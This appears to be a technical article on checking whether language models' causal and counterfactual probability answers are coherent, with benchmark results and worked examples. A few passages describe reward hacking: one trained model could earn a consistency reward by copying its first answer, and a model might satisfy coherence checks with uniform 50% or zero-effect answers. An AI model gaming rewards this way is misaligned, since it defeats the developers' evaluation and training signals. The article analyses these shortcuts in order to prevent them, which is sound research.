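| Answer needed | Question to add to the description |
|---|---|
| P(x) | What percentage of the 1,000 take the tablets? |
| P(y\|x) | Of the people who take the tablets, what percentage recover? |
| P(y\|x') | Of the people who go without, what percentage recover? |
| P(y_x) | Suppose all 1,000 took the tablets. What percentage of the 1,000 would recover? |
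| P(y_x') | Suppose no one could get the tablets. What percentage of the 1,000 would recover? |
| P(y_x \| x') | Suppose all 1,000 took the tablets. Of the people who in fact go without, what percentage would recover? |
| PN | Of the people who take the tablets and recover, what percentage would have stayed ill without them? |
| PS | Of the people who go without and stay ill, what percentage would have recovered with the tablets? |
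| PNS | What percentage of the 1,000 would recover with the tablets but stay ill without them? |

A vaguer question, such as "How many people would recover if they took the tablets?", could mean either P(y_x) or P(y_x | x').

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives a good example of careful wording. A laboratory has records of 500 batteries from two production lines. Its technicians chose slow or fast charging for each battery, and only the production line affected both their choice and how well the battery lasted. Of the 341 batteries charged slowly, 204 (59.8%) kept more than 80% of their capacity. The interventional question is how likely a battery picked at random from all 500 would be to do so if it were charged slowly "regardless of whether it came from the older production line". The correct answer is 52.6%, which is lower than 59.8% because the technicians used slow charging mostly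 for batteries from the newer line, which last longer.

The tester also has to decide whether to include figures in the description. If it includes records and the results of a trial, P(y_x | x') can be calculated from them, and only PN, PS and PNS leave room for judgement. An invented medicine is best in this case, since the model can't recall the answers from its training data. If the description contains no figures, every answer is the model's own estimate, and the medicine should be real so that the model has something to base its estimates on.

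The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation. A model that has already answered 40%, 70% and 64% in one conversation can work out that 60% of the non-takers would recover with the medicine, and so pass the check even if it would have answered that question differently on its own. Potash therefore sends each question as a new call, in which the model can't see its other answers. The tester has to repeat the full description each time, because the model would otherwise have to fill in the details itself and may do so differently in each conversation.

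Some disagreement will remain because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. To measure this, Potash asks some questions in three wordings, which begin "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". For each wording, Potash calculates the gap between two answers that should agree. Suppose a tester does this with the identity for P(y_x). Gaps of +6, −5 and −1 percentage points average zero, so the model's answers are unstable but show no consistent contradiction. Gaps of +5, +6 and +4 show a contradiction that persists across all three wordings.

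An average of three gaps still contains some noise, which Potash subtracts:

(persistent gap)² = the average over all items of (mean gap)² − σ²/3

Here σ² is the variance between wordings, and a negative value under the square root counts as zero. For the gaps +5, +6 and +4, the mean is 5 and σ² is 1, so the persistent gap is √(25 − 1/3), or 4.97 points. For the gaps +6, −5 and −1, the persistent gap is zero.

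### Stated probabilities from current models

No published study seems to have tested whether a language model's own stated probabilities satisfy the identity that joins all three kinds of answer, or the Tian–Pearl relations. Potash's study comes closest, but it mainly tests the law of total probability, one of the identity's two ingredients.

In one item from Potash, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and some are more careful than others. The model gives the probability that the plant will close (the correct answer is 0.307), that a certain newspaper is careful (0.258), and that the plant will close if that newspaper is careful (0.114) or careless (0.374). The correct answers are consistent with one another because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash can therefore compare a model's answers with one another and, separately, with the correct answers.

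The table shows the results for seven models on the same 1,590 prompts. The gaps are in log-odds, a scale on which going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Noise from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
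| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent gap covers only the reworded questions and gives extra weight to large gaps, so it is better to compare models within a column than to compare columns.

The average gap is less than 2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but GLM's is mostly noise, which averaging several answers would reduce. Much of Gemini's gap remains across Potash's wordings of the question. A fixed correction wouldn't remove that gap, because its size differs from item to item.

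Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, while Gemini, GLM and Grok used 4,400 to 7,200. Within every model, answers with larger gaps between them tended to be further from the truth. This is partly automatic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be nearly right.

Only 5 of the 95 items that all seven models answered were causal, and all of these were about batteries. Each model gave P(y_x) directly. In other calls, it gave the share of batteries from each production line and the success rate for each line and charging method, from which Potash calculated what P(y_x) should be. The two figures nearly always agreed. The exceptions were one answer each from DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3, both about the same set of 300 batteries:

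| Model | Supposition | Direct answer | Implied by its other answers | Rate among batteries actually charged that way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | All charged slowly | 67.35% | 60.5% | 67.35% |
| GLM 5.3 | All charged fast | 37.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% |

Both models answered an interventional question with the observational rate. They had all the figures they needed, and their other answers about these batteries were right. Recent models can therefore usually adjust for a confounder when the question names it and supplies the counts, though five items are too few to estimate how often they make this mistake.

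None of the questions was counterfactual, but a tester could easily add some. In the example with 500 batteries, the technicians charged 159 fast, and a tester could ask how many of those would have kept their capacity with slow charging. If all 500 were charged slowly, 52.6% of them, or 263, would keep their capacity. These include the 204 slow-charged batteries that did keep it, so the other 59 must be fast-charged, and the answer should be 59 of 159, or 37%.

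The tester could also ask what share of the 204 would have lost their capacity with fast charging. This is PN, and the figures don't determine it. Counting within each production line limits it to between 14% and 48%. If the model also gives PS and PNS, its three answers have to satisfy Tian and Pearl's lemma:

500 × PNS = 204 × PN + 108 × PS

The 108 are the fast-charged batteries that lost their capacity.

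Other recent work covers parts of such a test. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) checks whether models' probabilities for a hierarchy of categories are coherent, but the categories aren't causal. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a method for inferring what a language model agent would have done in a different situation. The paper proves that the method's counterfactual answers for individual cases average out to the interventional answer, as they should. The proof doesn't show whether a model's own stated answers would do the same.

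### Yes-or-no answers about single cases

Most earlier studies of PN and PS compared models' answers with a known truth. Their results from before 2025 are outdated because they concern much weaker models, but their methods are still useful to testers. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) directly scored answers to questions about PN and PS. GPT-4 did best, with an average accuracy of 14.5% on PN and 12.6% on PS, though its accuracy on PS varied more between prompts than any other model's.

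González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, instead asked yes-or-no questions about many single cases and calculated PN and PS from the answers. For each number from 1 to 400, they asked the model whether 6 divides it. They then asked again, telling the model to imagine that the number had 3 as a prime factor if it didn't, or lacked it if it did, while keeping all its other prime factors. Here x is having the factor 3, and y is being divisible by 6.

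The true PN is 1, because no number is divisible by 6 without a factor of 3. The true PS is 0.50, because 134 of the 267 numbers that lack the factor are even. GPT-4's answers gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. GPT-3.5-turbo was nearly perfect on the factual questions but wrong on more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones. On harder problems about sums of three integers and sharing sweets at a party, none of GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 matched the true PN and PS.

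Some estimates of PN and PS were negative, which González and Nori attribute to inconsistencies between the factual and counterfactual answers. But one factual and one counterfactual answer about the same number can't contradict each other, because any such pair puts the number in one of the eight cells. So 400 pairs always fill a table like the one for the hundred people, however many of the answers are wrong.

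The negative values seem to come from the calculation instead. In one test, González and Nori took the correct counterfactual answers and changed 20% of them at random, which made PN negative. The monotonic formula for PN requires P(y_x'), the share of all 400 numbers that would be divisible by 6 without a factor of 3. The published figures fit a calculation that used the share among only the 133 multiples of 3:

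| Way of calculating PN when 20% of the answers are wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| Count the multiples of 6 that, according to the answers, needed the factor 3 | 0.80 |
| Monotonic formula, with the share of all 400 numbers | 0.60 |
| Monotonic formula, with the share of the 133 multiples of 3 | −0.21 |

González and Nori also report that PN ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 when 5% of the answers are wrong. Using only the multiples of 3 gives 0.70, the middle of that range, while using all 400 numbers gives 0.90. If this reading is right, they took a rate for one group as the rate for the whole set, much as DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 did with the batteries.

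The formula can also give the wrong PN when monotonicity fails, as in the problem about sums. The task is to find how far the sum of three integers being even depends on one of them, M, being even. Whenever M and the sum are both even, an odd M would have made the sum odd, so PN is 1. But an even M makes the sum odd as often as even, so monotonicity fails. P(y) and P(y_x') are both 0.5, so the formula gives a PN of 0. González and Nori use the formula for both the true values and the models' values, so a model could match their benchmark by answering at random. GPT-2 did well on PN in this problem. Counting cases directly avoids both difficulties.

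*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does count errors case by case, because errors about different cases can cancel out. In the example of the hundred people, 18 of the 28 takers who recovered needed the medicine. Suppose a model's answers miss five of these 18 and wrongly include five of the other ten. The PN calculated from its answers is still 18/28, although the model is wrong about ten people.

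The paper's "necessity inconsistency rate" measures how common such errors are. Each case falls into one of three classes: x and y both occurred and x was necessary for y, both occurred and x wasn't necessary, or they didn't both occur. The rate is the share of cases that the model's answers put in the wrong class, which is 10 in 100 here. The sufficiency inconsistency rate does the same for cases where neither x nor y occurred.

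Despite their name, these rates compare a model's answers with the truth, not with each other. Suppose a model answers every factual question about the hundred people correctly, but its counterfactual answers imply that the medicine makes no difference to anyone. Its answers are perfectly coherent, but its necessity inconsistency rate is 0.18, because it is wrong about the 18 takers who needed the medicine, and its sufficiency inconsistency rate is 0.12.

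Hüyük and colleagues then tried to lower the rates by training Phi-3 mini, a small model from Microsoft, on factual and counterfactual questions with known answers. They compared three methods:

- *Correct answers*: the model learns to imitate correct answers to single questions.
- *Single preferences*: the model gives several answers to each question and learns to prefer the correct ones.
- *Paired preferences*: the model answers a factual and a counterfactual question together and learns to prefer pairs that get necessity and sufficiency right.

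The table shows average inconsistency rates after training on problems about breast cancer treatment, power line faults and school mathematics. An untrained model would score 1, and lower is better. A, B and C are conditions in a problem, where A affects B and B affects C.

| Test question | Correct answers | Single preferences | Paired preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cause and effect as in training | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
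| Same effect, new cause | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Same cause, new effect | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| A's effect on C, after training on A to B and B to C | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| B's effect on C, after training on A to B and A to C | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| A's effect on B, after training on A to C and B to C | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training on the relevant cause and effect roughly halved the errors. But when the cause stayed the same and the effect was new, every training method made the model worse, especially paired preferences. A model that has learned to answer one set of counterfactual questions may therefore be less reliable on another that looks similar.

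*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two rates to more models, again measuring agreement with the truth. The researchers turned problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, into short computer programs. They could change a condition in a program and run it to find the correct counterfactual answer. On 50 problems, OpenAI's o1 had the lowest rates, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small Llama models had the highest.

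Xu and colleagues also found that most models solved about 95% of the original GSM8K problems, but nearly all of them lost around 10 percentage points when only the numbers in the problems changed, which suggests that they had partly memorized the originals. The team used GPT-4o to put the altered programs into words, and a manual check found that 6.67% of one type of counterfactual question was unclear or had the wrong answer attached. Testers who generate questions automatically should therefore check a sample of them before attributing a mismatch to the model.

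### Several steps in a causal chain

*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model's answers agree with each other as well as with the truth. It uses questions about several steps of a causal chain because answers to those may be inconsistent, whereas a factual and a counterfactual answer about one cause and one effect are always consistent.

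Suppose a medicine helps people recover only by breaking their fever. Suppose also that neither step ever works in reverse, and that the background conditions behind one step are independent of those behind the other. The medicine then helps someone only if their fever needs it to break and their recovery needs the fever to break. The shares therefore multiply:

PNS(medicine → recovery) = PNS(medicine → fever breaks) × PNS(fever breaks → recovery)

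If the values on the right are 0.50 and 0.60, the value on the left must be 0.30. This requires assuming that no step works in reverse. Otherwise, the medicine could also help some people by keeping up a fever they need to recover, and the product would not count them.

Maasch's web page of the same name (2025) explains how to get these values from a language model. The tester describes an invented world with definite rules, then asks whether the outcome occurs, once supposing the cause is present and once supposing it is absent. Because the rules are monotonic and the tester sets the cause, PNS is the share of yes answers with the cause minus the share without it. Maasch and colleagues used 1,000 sets of background conditions for each PNS value and asked about each set five times. They needed samples this large because chance errors can make the product differ from the value for the whole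 chain.

They sort models by whether their values are close to the truth ("valid") and close to one another ("consistent"). For a true value of 0.30 and a tolerance of 10%, the types might look like this:

| Type | Value for the whole chain | Product of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and consistent | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Valid but inconsistent | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Invalid but consistent | 0.20 | 0.20 |
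| Invalid and inconsistent | 0.35 | 0.20 |

In the second row, both values are within 10% of the truth, but they are more than 10% apart.

Maasch and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families on a puzzle about sharing sweets, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Errors increased with the complexity of the causal path for every model except o1. Some models misread the rules. Others read them correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, stopped reasoning too early, or made numerical errors.

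A mismatch in this test shows that the answers contradict the rules of the puzzle, but the same answers could be consistent with each other in a different causal model. For example, if the medicine also helped in some way other than by breaking the fever, its PNS could be 0.35 even though the product of the steps is 0.20. Before using the multiplication rule for a real medicine, a tester would have to check whether it helps patients recover in any other way.

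### Changing a question and changing it back

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement between a model's answers without needing the correct ones. The model answers a question, changes the question and answers the new version, then changes it back and answers again. For example, if a problem says that a baker sells 16 eggs, the model might next answer as if she sold 10, and then as if she sold 16 after all. Its first and last answers should be the same.

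This check is close to a test of the consistency rule, since the final supposition sets X to the value it already had in the original problem. The first and last answers can agree even if both are wrong. The check also ignores the middle answer, so a model could get the version with 10 eggs wrong and still pass.

A mismatch can also occur without a contradiction. The model writes the changes itself and can get them wrong. In one example, the small model Llama 3.2 3B was supposed to undo its change but repeated it, so its last question differed from the original and a different answer didn't contradict the first. Lin and colleagues also compare answers as strings of characters, so two ways of writing the same number can count as a mismatch. A tester could avoid the first problem by writing both changes and the second by comparing values.

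Lin and colleagues tested six small open models, two each from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On GSM8K, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent. The reverse was true on CruxEval, a set of questions about what short computer programs do. Accuracy and consistency were both low on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Lin and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized many GSM8K answers, which would help them answer the original question but not change it and then change it back.

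They also used agreement to choose between answers. The model repeats all three steps until its first and last answers agree, which took 3.97 attempts on average. The benefits varied:

| Test | Effect of choosing answers that agree |
|---|---|
| GSM8K with an added condition or irrelevant information | More accurate for most models, but Qwen models did poorly with irrelevant information if the prompt included worked examples |
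| CruxEval with a counterfactual change | More accurate for Llama models, worse for the others |
| Original GSM8K | Little or no improvement over giving the model worked examples |

The Qwen models did better with instructions alone, perhaps because the examples disrupted how they usually check their reasoning. Choosing answers this way can help only if a model's wrong answers are less stable than its right ones. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers will agree on the first attempt.

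In another experiment, Lin and colleagues used agreement as a reward in training. On the altered GSM8K problems, this worked slightly better than choosing between answers. But the model wrote all three answers in a single text, so it could earn the reward by copying its first answer into the last step. Lin and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent this. They suggest that if copying is a serious concern, the three steps could run separately, each given only the previous step's answer. This takes more computing time and makes training more complicated.

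If a developer rewarded a model for satisfying the identity, asking the questions in separate conversations wouldn't remove every shortcut. The model could satisfy the identity by answering 50% to every question, because 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50. Adding PN, PS and PNS would rule this out, since Tian and Pearl's lemma would require a PNS of 0.25. But the model could still earn the full reward by answering as if no treatment ever affected anyone, with PN, PS and PNS all zero. To prevent that, the developer would have to include some questions with known answers, as Hüyük and colleagues did, and reward the model for getting them right.

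## What agreement and disagreement show

When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, provided the questions were about the same people, treatment and outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Argentina's chance of getting through the group stage must then be at least 50%. If the model puts that chance at 40%, at least one forecast is wrong, but we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

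The gap between two answers sets a minimum for their combined error. Suppose a language model's other answers imply that 66.4% of the hundred people would recover if everyone took the medicine, but its direct answer is 64%. Whatever the true percentage is, the errors in the two figures must add up to at least 2.4 percentage points.

### Finding the wrong answer

Suppose a model answers that 40% of people take a medicine, that 70% of those recover, that 64% of everyone would recover with it, and that 50% of the people who don't take it would have recovered if they had. These answers break the identity for P(y_x), which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 58% instead of 64%. A tester can often find the mistake by checking the observational and interventional answers against data.

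| What the tester has confirmed | Where the mistake could be |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any of the four answers |
| The first two answers, from records | The 64% or the 50% |
| The first three answers, from records and a trial | Only the 50%, which should be 60% |

The same method shows where DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 went wrong about the batteries. Potash's exact counts confirmed all the models' other figures, so the mistakes had to be in their direct answers. Both models also answered correctly about the other charging method, so they don't seem to have misunderstood the records.

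Potash found that no rule for choosing between a model's two answers without data, such as trusting the one it worked out in pieces, is reliable for every model. When the two answers were far apart, the one worked out in pieces was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Some mistakes can't be located even with perfect data. For example, the PN of 0.80, PS of 0.30 and PNS of 0.40 together violate Tian and Pearl's lemma. All three values are wrong, but no further records or trials would show that.

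The way a tester measures a model's answers can also produce a contradiction. The tester can ask the model to write down a probability, or measure the probability that its reply begins with "yes", and the two probabilities can differ. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) attributes part of the incoherence it finds in language models to this choice of method rather than to the models' underlying judgments. A tester should therefore use the same method for every question.

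### What experiments leave open

Agreement proves less than disagreement does. A language model's counterfactual answers can be wrong even when its observational and interventional answers are all correct and the counterfactual answers are coherent with them, because more than one causal model usually fits everything that records and experiments could show.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove this in general with their causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, no level of the ladder "collapses" to a lower one. A level collapses to a lower one, for a given model, if every other model with the same answers at the lower level also has the same answers at the higher level. If imagining collapsed to doing, experiments could answer every counterfactual question.

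Here, "almost every" means that the exceptions, the models for which some level collapses, have zero volume in the space of models, just as a line has zero area. Each model is a point in this space, and its coordinates are its counterfactual probabilities. For the medicine, these are the eight cells of the table. If we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the space, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

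In some models, the interventional answers determine the counterfactual ones. If a fair coin determines X, and Y is always equal to X, then everyone is *helped*, and a trial is enough to show it. But for every model, there is another with the same observational answers and different interventional ones.

A small change to the table shows why collapse is so rare. Replacing one *always* taker and one *never* taker with one *helped* taker and one *harmed* taker changes neither the records nor the trial results, because in either pair one person recovers with the medicine and one would recover without it. But the 28 takers who recovered now include 19 *helped* people instead of 18, so PN rises from 0.643 to 0.679. The proof by Bareinboim and colleagues uses a similar exchange of probability, small enough to be possible in nearly any model.

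Researchers can get around the theorem by making assumptions, such as that the medicine harms no one. But Ibeling and Icard prove that if an assumption is strong enough to let us infer any counterfactual from experiments, even unlimited data from every possible experiment can't verify it. The assumption has to be justified by something else, such as knowledge of how the medicine works in the body.

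### Two coins

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example, adapted from Pearl, in which two models agree on everything except counterfactuals and could hardly disagree more about those. Two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, land 1 or 0. In both models X = U₁, so the first coin decides whether a patient takes a treatment. The models differ in how the patient's recovery, Y, depends on the second coin:

- *No effect*: Y = U₂
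- *Reversal*: Y = U₂ if X = 1, and Y = 1 − U₂ if X = 0

In the first model, the treatment does nothing. In the second, it reverses every patient's outcome, curing half of them and preventing the other half from recovering. In both, X and Y look like independent fair coins, whether we observe them or set X ourselves.

A third model from the same paper matches the other two in the records but not in a trial. The table shows all three models for 100 patients.

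| | No effect | Reversal | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Always* | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| *Helped* | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| *Harmed* | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| *Never* | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Recover, among takers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recover, among non-takers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Would recover if everyone took it | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Would recover if no one took it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| PNS | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A trial would rule out either the third model or the other two. But no trial could distinguish *no effect* from *reversal*, although PNS is 0 under *no effect* and 0.50 under *reversal*. If a patient took the treatment and died, *no effect* implies that she would have died without it too, while *reversal* implies that she would have lived.

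A language model could therefore answer every question as if *no effect* were true when *reversal* was true, and no check or experiment on X and Y would reveal the error.

The answer "X has no effect on anyone" is coherent whatever the records show. For the hundred people, it means that 58% would recover whether everyone or no one took the medicine. The table would have 28 *always* and 12 *never* among the takers, and 30 *always* and 30 *never* among the non-takers. A trial would show that this answer is false, but a coherence check alone would not.

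### Answers computed from one model

A system can also guarantee coherence by computing all its answers from a single causal model. For example, a language model could write out a table of eight cells, then use a short program to add up the cells for each question. Its answers would pass every check described so far, even if it had made up the numbers in the table.

Researchers have built systems that learn such a model from data. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) introduces neural causal models, structural causal models that use neural networks for their equations. They can represent anything that other structural causal models can, so they can fit the data and still be wrong. They therefore still need assumptions about the causal structure. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the method to counterfactuals. It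 gives an algorithm that checks whether the data and assumptions determine the answer to a counterfactual question before estimating that answer.

That extra step matters because a model that fits the data perfectly will give an exact figure for PN even when the data don't support one. Two neural causal models could both be perfectly coherent and match the records and the trial for the hundred people, yet one could give a PN of 0.58 and the other 0.95. Comparing them would show that the data don't determine PN, which checking either one alone could not show.

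Examining such a system's model makes more sense than checking its answers against each other. If a language model writes a table with no *harmed* people, a doctor can see that assumption and dispute it. A tester should also confirm that the answers come from the table, since a language model might write one and then answer without using it.

### How much the verified answers narrow the rest

Coherence is more informative once records and a trial have confirmed the model's observational and interventional answers. Its counterfactual answers then have to be consistent with those confirmed facts as well as with each other, and the Tian–Pearl bounds give the range of values they can still take.

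The width of the range for PN is the smallest of four counts, divided by the number of takers who had the outcome. The four counts are the takers who had the outcome, those who didn't, those who would have had it without the treatment, and those who wouldn't have had it without the treatment.

| Case | Had the outcome | Didn't | Would have had it without treatment | Wouldn't | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
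| The lawsuit (outcome: death) | 2 | 998 | 0 | 1,000 | Exactly 1 |
| The hundred people | 28 | 12 | 12 | 28 | 0.571 to 1 |
| The two coins | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 to 1 |

In the lawsuit example, the smallest count is zero, so the data determine PN exactly. In the example with a hundred people, the smallest count is 12, and PN can lie anywhere from 0.571 to 1, a range of width 12/28, or 0.429. In the two-coin example, the smallest count is as large as it can be, so the data don't narrow the range of PN.

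Passing the check is good evidence of good judgment only if a model with poor judgment would probably have failed, so agreement means something different in each case. A language model that chose PN at random between 0 and 1 would almost certainly fail in the lawsuit, fail 57% of the time for the hundred people, and always pass for the two coins.

Even a demanding check can't show which answer inside the range is correct. The data for the hundred people rule out a PN of 0.50, but 0.95 fits them as well as the true value of 0.64. A model with a good record on observational and interventional questions may still give the wrong PN, because PN also depends on how many takers would recover both with the medicine and without it.

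Philosophers have studied a similar problem, which is how much our confidence should rise when witnesses' stories fit together. According to *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, this depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Several answers from one language model are weaker evidence than the same answers from separate witnesses, because a single false belief, such as that the medicine does nothing, could produce all of them.

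### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Coherence could still be a useful sign of accuracy if models that contradict themselves less tend to be right more often. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting, where researchers can check predictions against what later happens.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. It sometimes gave very different evaluations of a position and its mirror image, which should be equally good for the player. Giving the program more time to search made it more consistent. But among programs with different designs, the stronger ones weren't necessarily more consistent.

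Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

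| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The law of total probability is the check most like the identity for P(y_x), and it predicted accuracy poorly on the first measure of inconsistency. On a second measure, its correlations were 0.77 and 0.06, so the result depends heavily on the measure and the questions. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on a general knowledge exam also predicted accuracy, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38.

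Potash's finding that large gaps go with large errors avoids that problem, because it holds within each model. The correlation between the gap and the error in the direct answer ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, and direct answers with large gaps were two to five times as far from the truth as those with small gaps. Part of this link is automatic, but a tester with limited time should still look first at the answers that disagree most.

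A check stops being useful for comparing models once nearly all of them pass. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it evaluated did very well on two simple consistency measures. The Tian–Pearl relations are probably harder to satisfy by reproducing learned answer patterns, but no one seems to have tested whether satisfying them predicts accuracy.

Coherence is also different from calibration. A model is well calibrated if events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that models that appeared well calibrated were less confident about the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common calibration methods did nothing to fix these contradictions.

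### Making answers coherent

If incoherent answers tend to be less accurate, it seems natural to correct them by moving them to the nearest coherent values. This has some theoretical support. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) proves that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is at least as accurate whatever the facts turn out to be, and more accurate in some cases.

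An example from Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, shows how this works. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second can't be more likely than the first, and the nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. The total squared error falls for every possible result:

| Result | Total error before | Total error after |
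|---|---|---|
| The candidate doesn't win by 1% | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| The candidate wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| The candidate wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |

But this guarantee covers only the total. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and the correction makes it less accurate.

The same thing can happen with counterfactual answers. Take the PN of 0.80, PS of 0.30 and PNS of 0.40 for the hundred people. We can express all three as shares of the whole population, move those shares to the nearest coherent values, and convert them back:

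| | Original answer | Corrected answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| PN | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| PS | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| PNS | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The corrected shares are closer to the truth overall, and PS is now almost exactly right. But PN is less accurate than before, so a court that cared only about PN would do better with the uncorrected shares.

Experiments have had similarly uneven results. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports that rescaling a small model's probabilities removed much of their incoherence but hardly changed their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy particular checks and found that this did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

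Yuan and colleagues compared several methods on forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. For each of 1,587 questions, they generated related questions whose answers had to be consistent, and measured accuracy on the original questions.

| Method | Reduction in contradictions | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | 100% | 2.8% better |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile the forecasts | 100% | 4.0% worse |
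| Average ten forecasts for each question | 42–53% | 6.6% better |
| Train a language model to reconcile the forecasts | 83–86% | 9.3% better |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were less accurate than the two that left some. The trained model did best because its input included the reasoning behind each forecast, which provided some basis for selecting which forecasts to change. Without that reasoning, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

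Its training also relied on the known outcomes of the original questions. A developer training a model to reconcile values of PN for real medicines would have no such outcomes. The developer could instead invent populations, since writing the table of response types fixes the true PN, but a model that learns to reconcile answers about invented medicines might not do as well with real ones.
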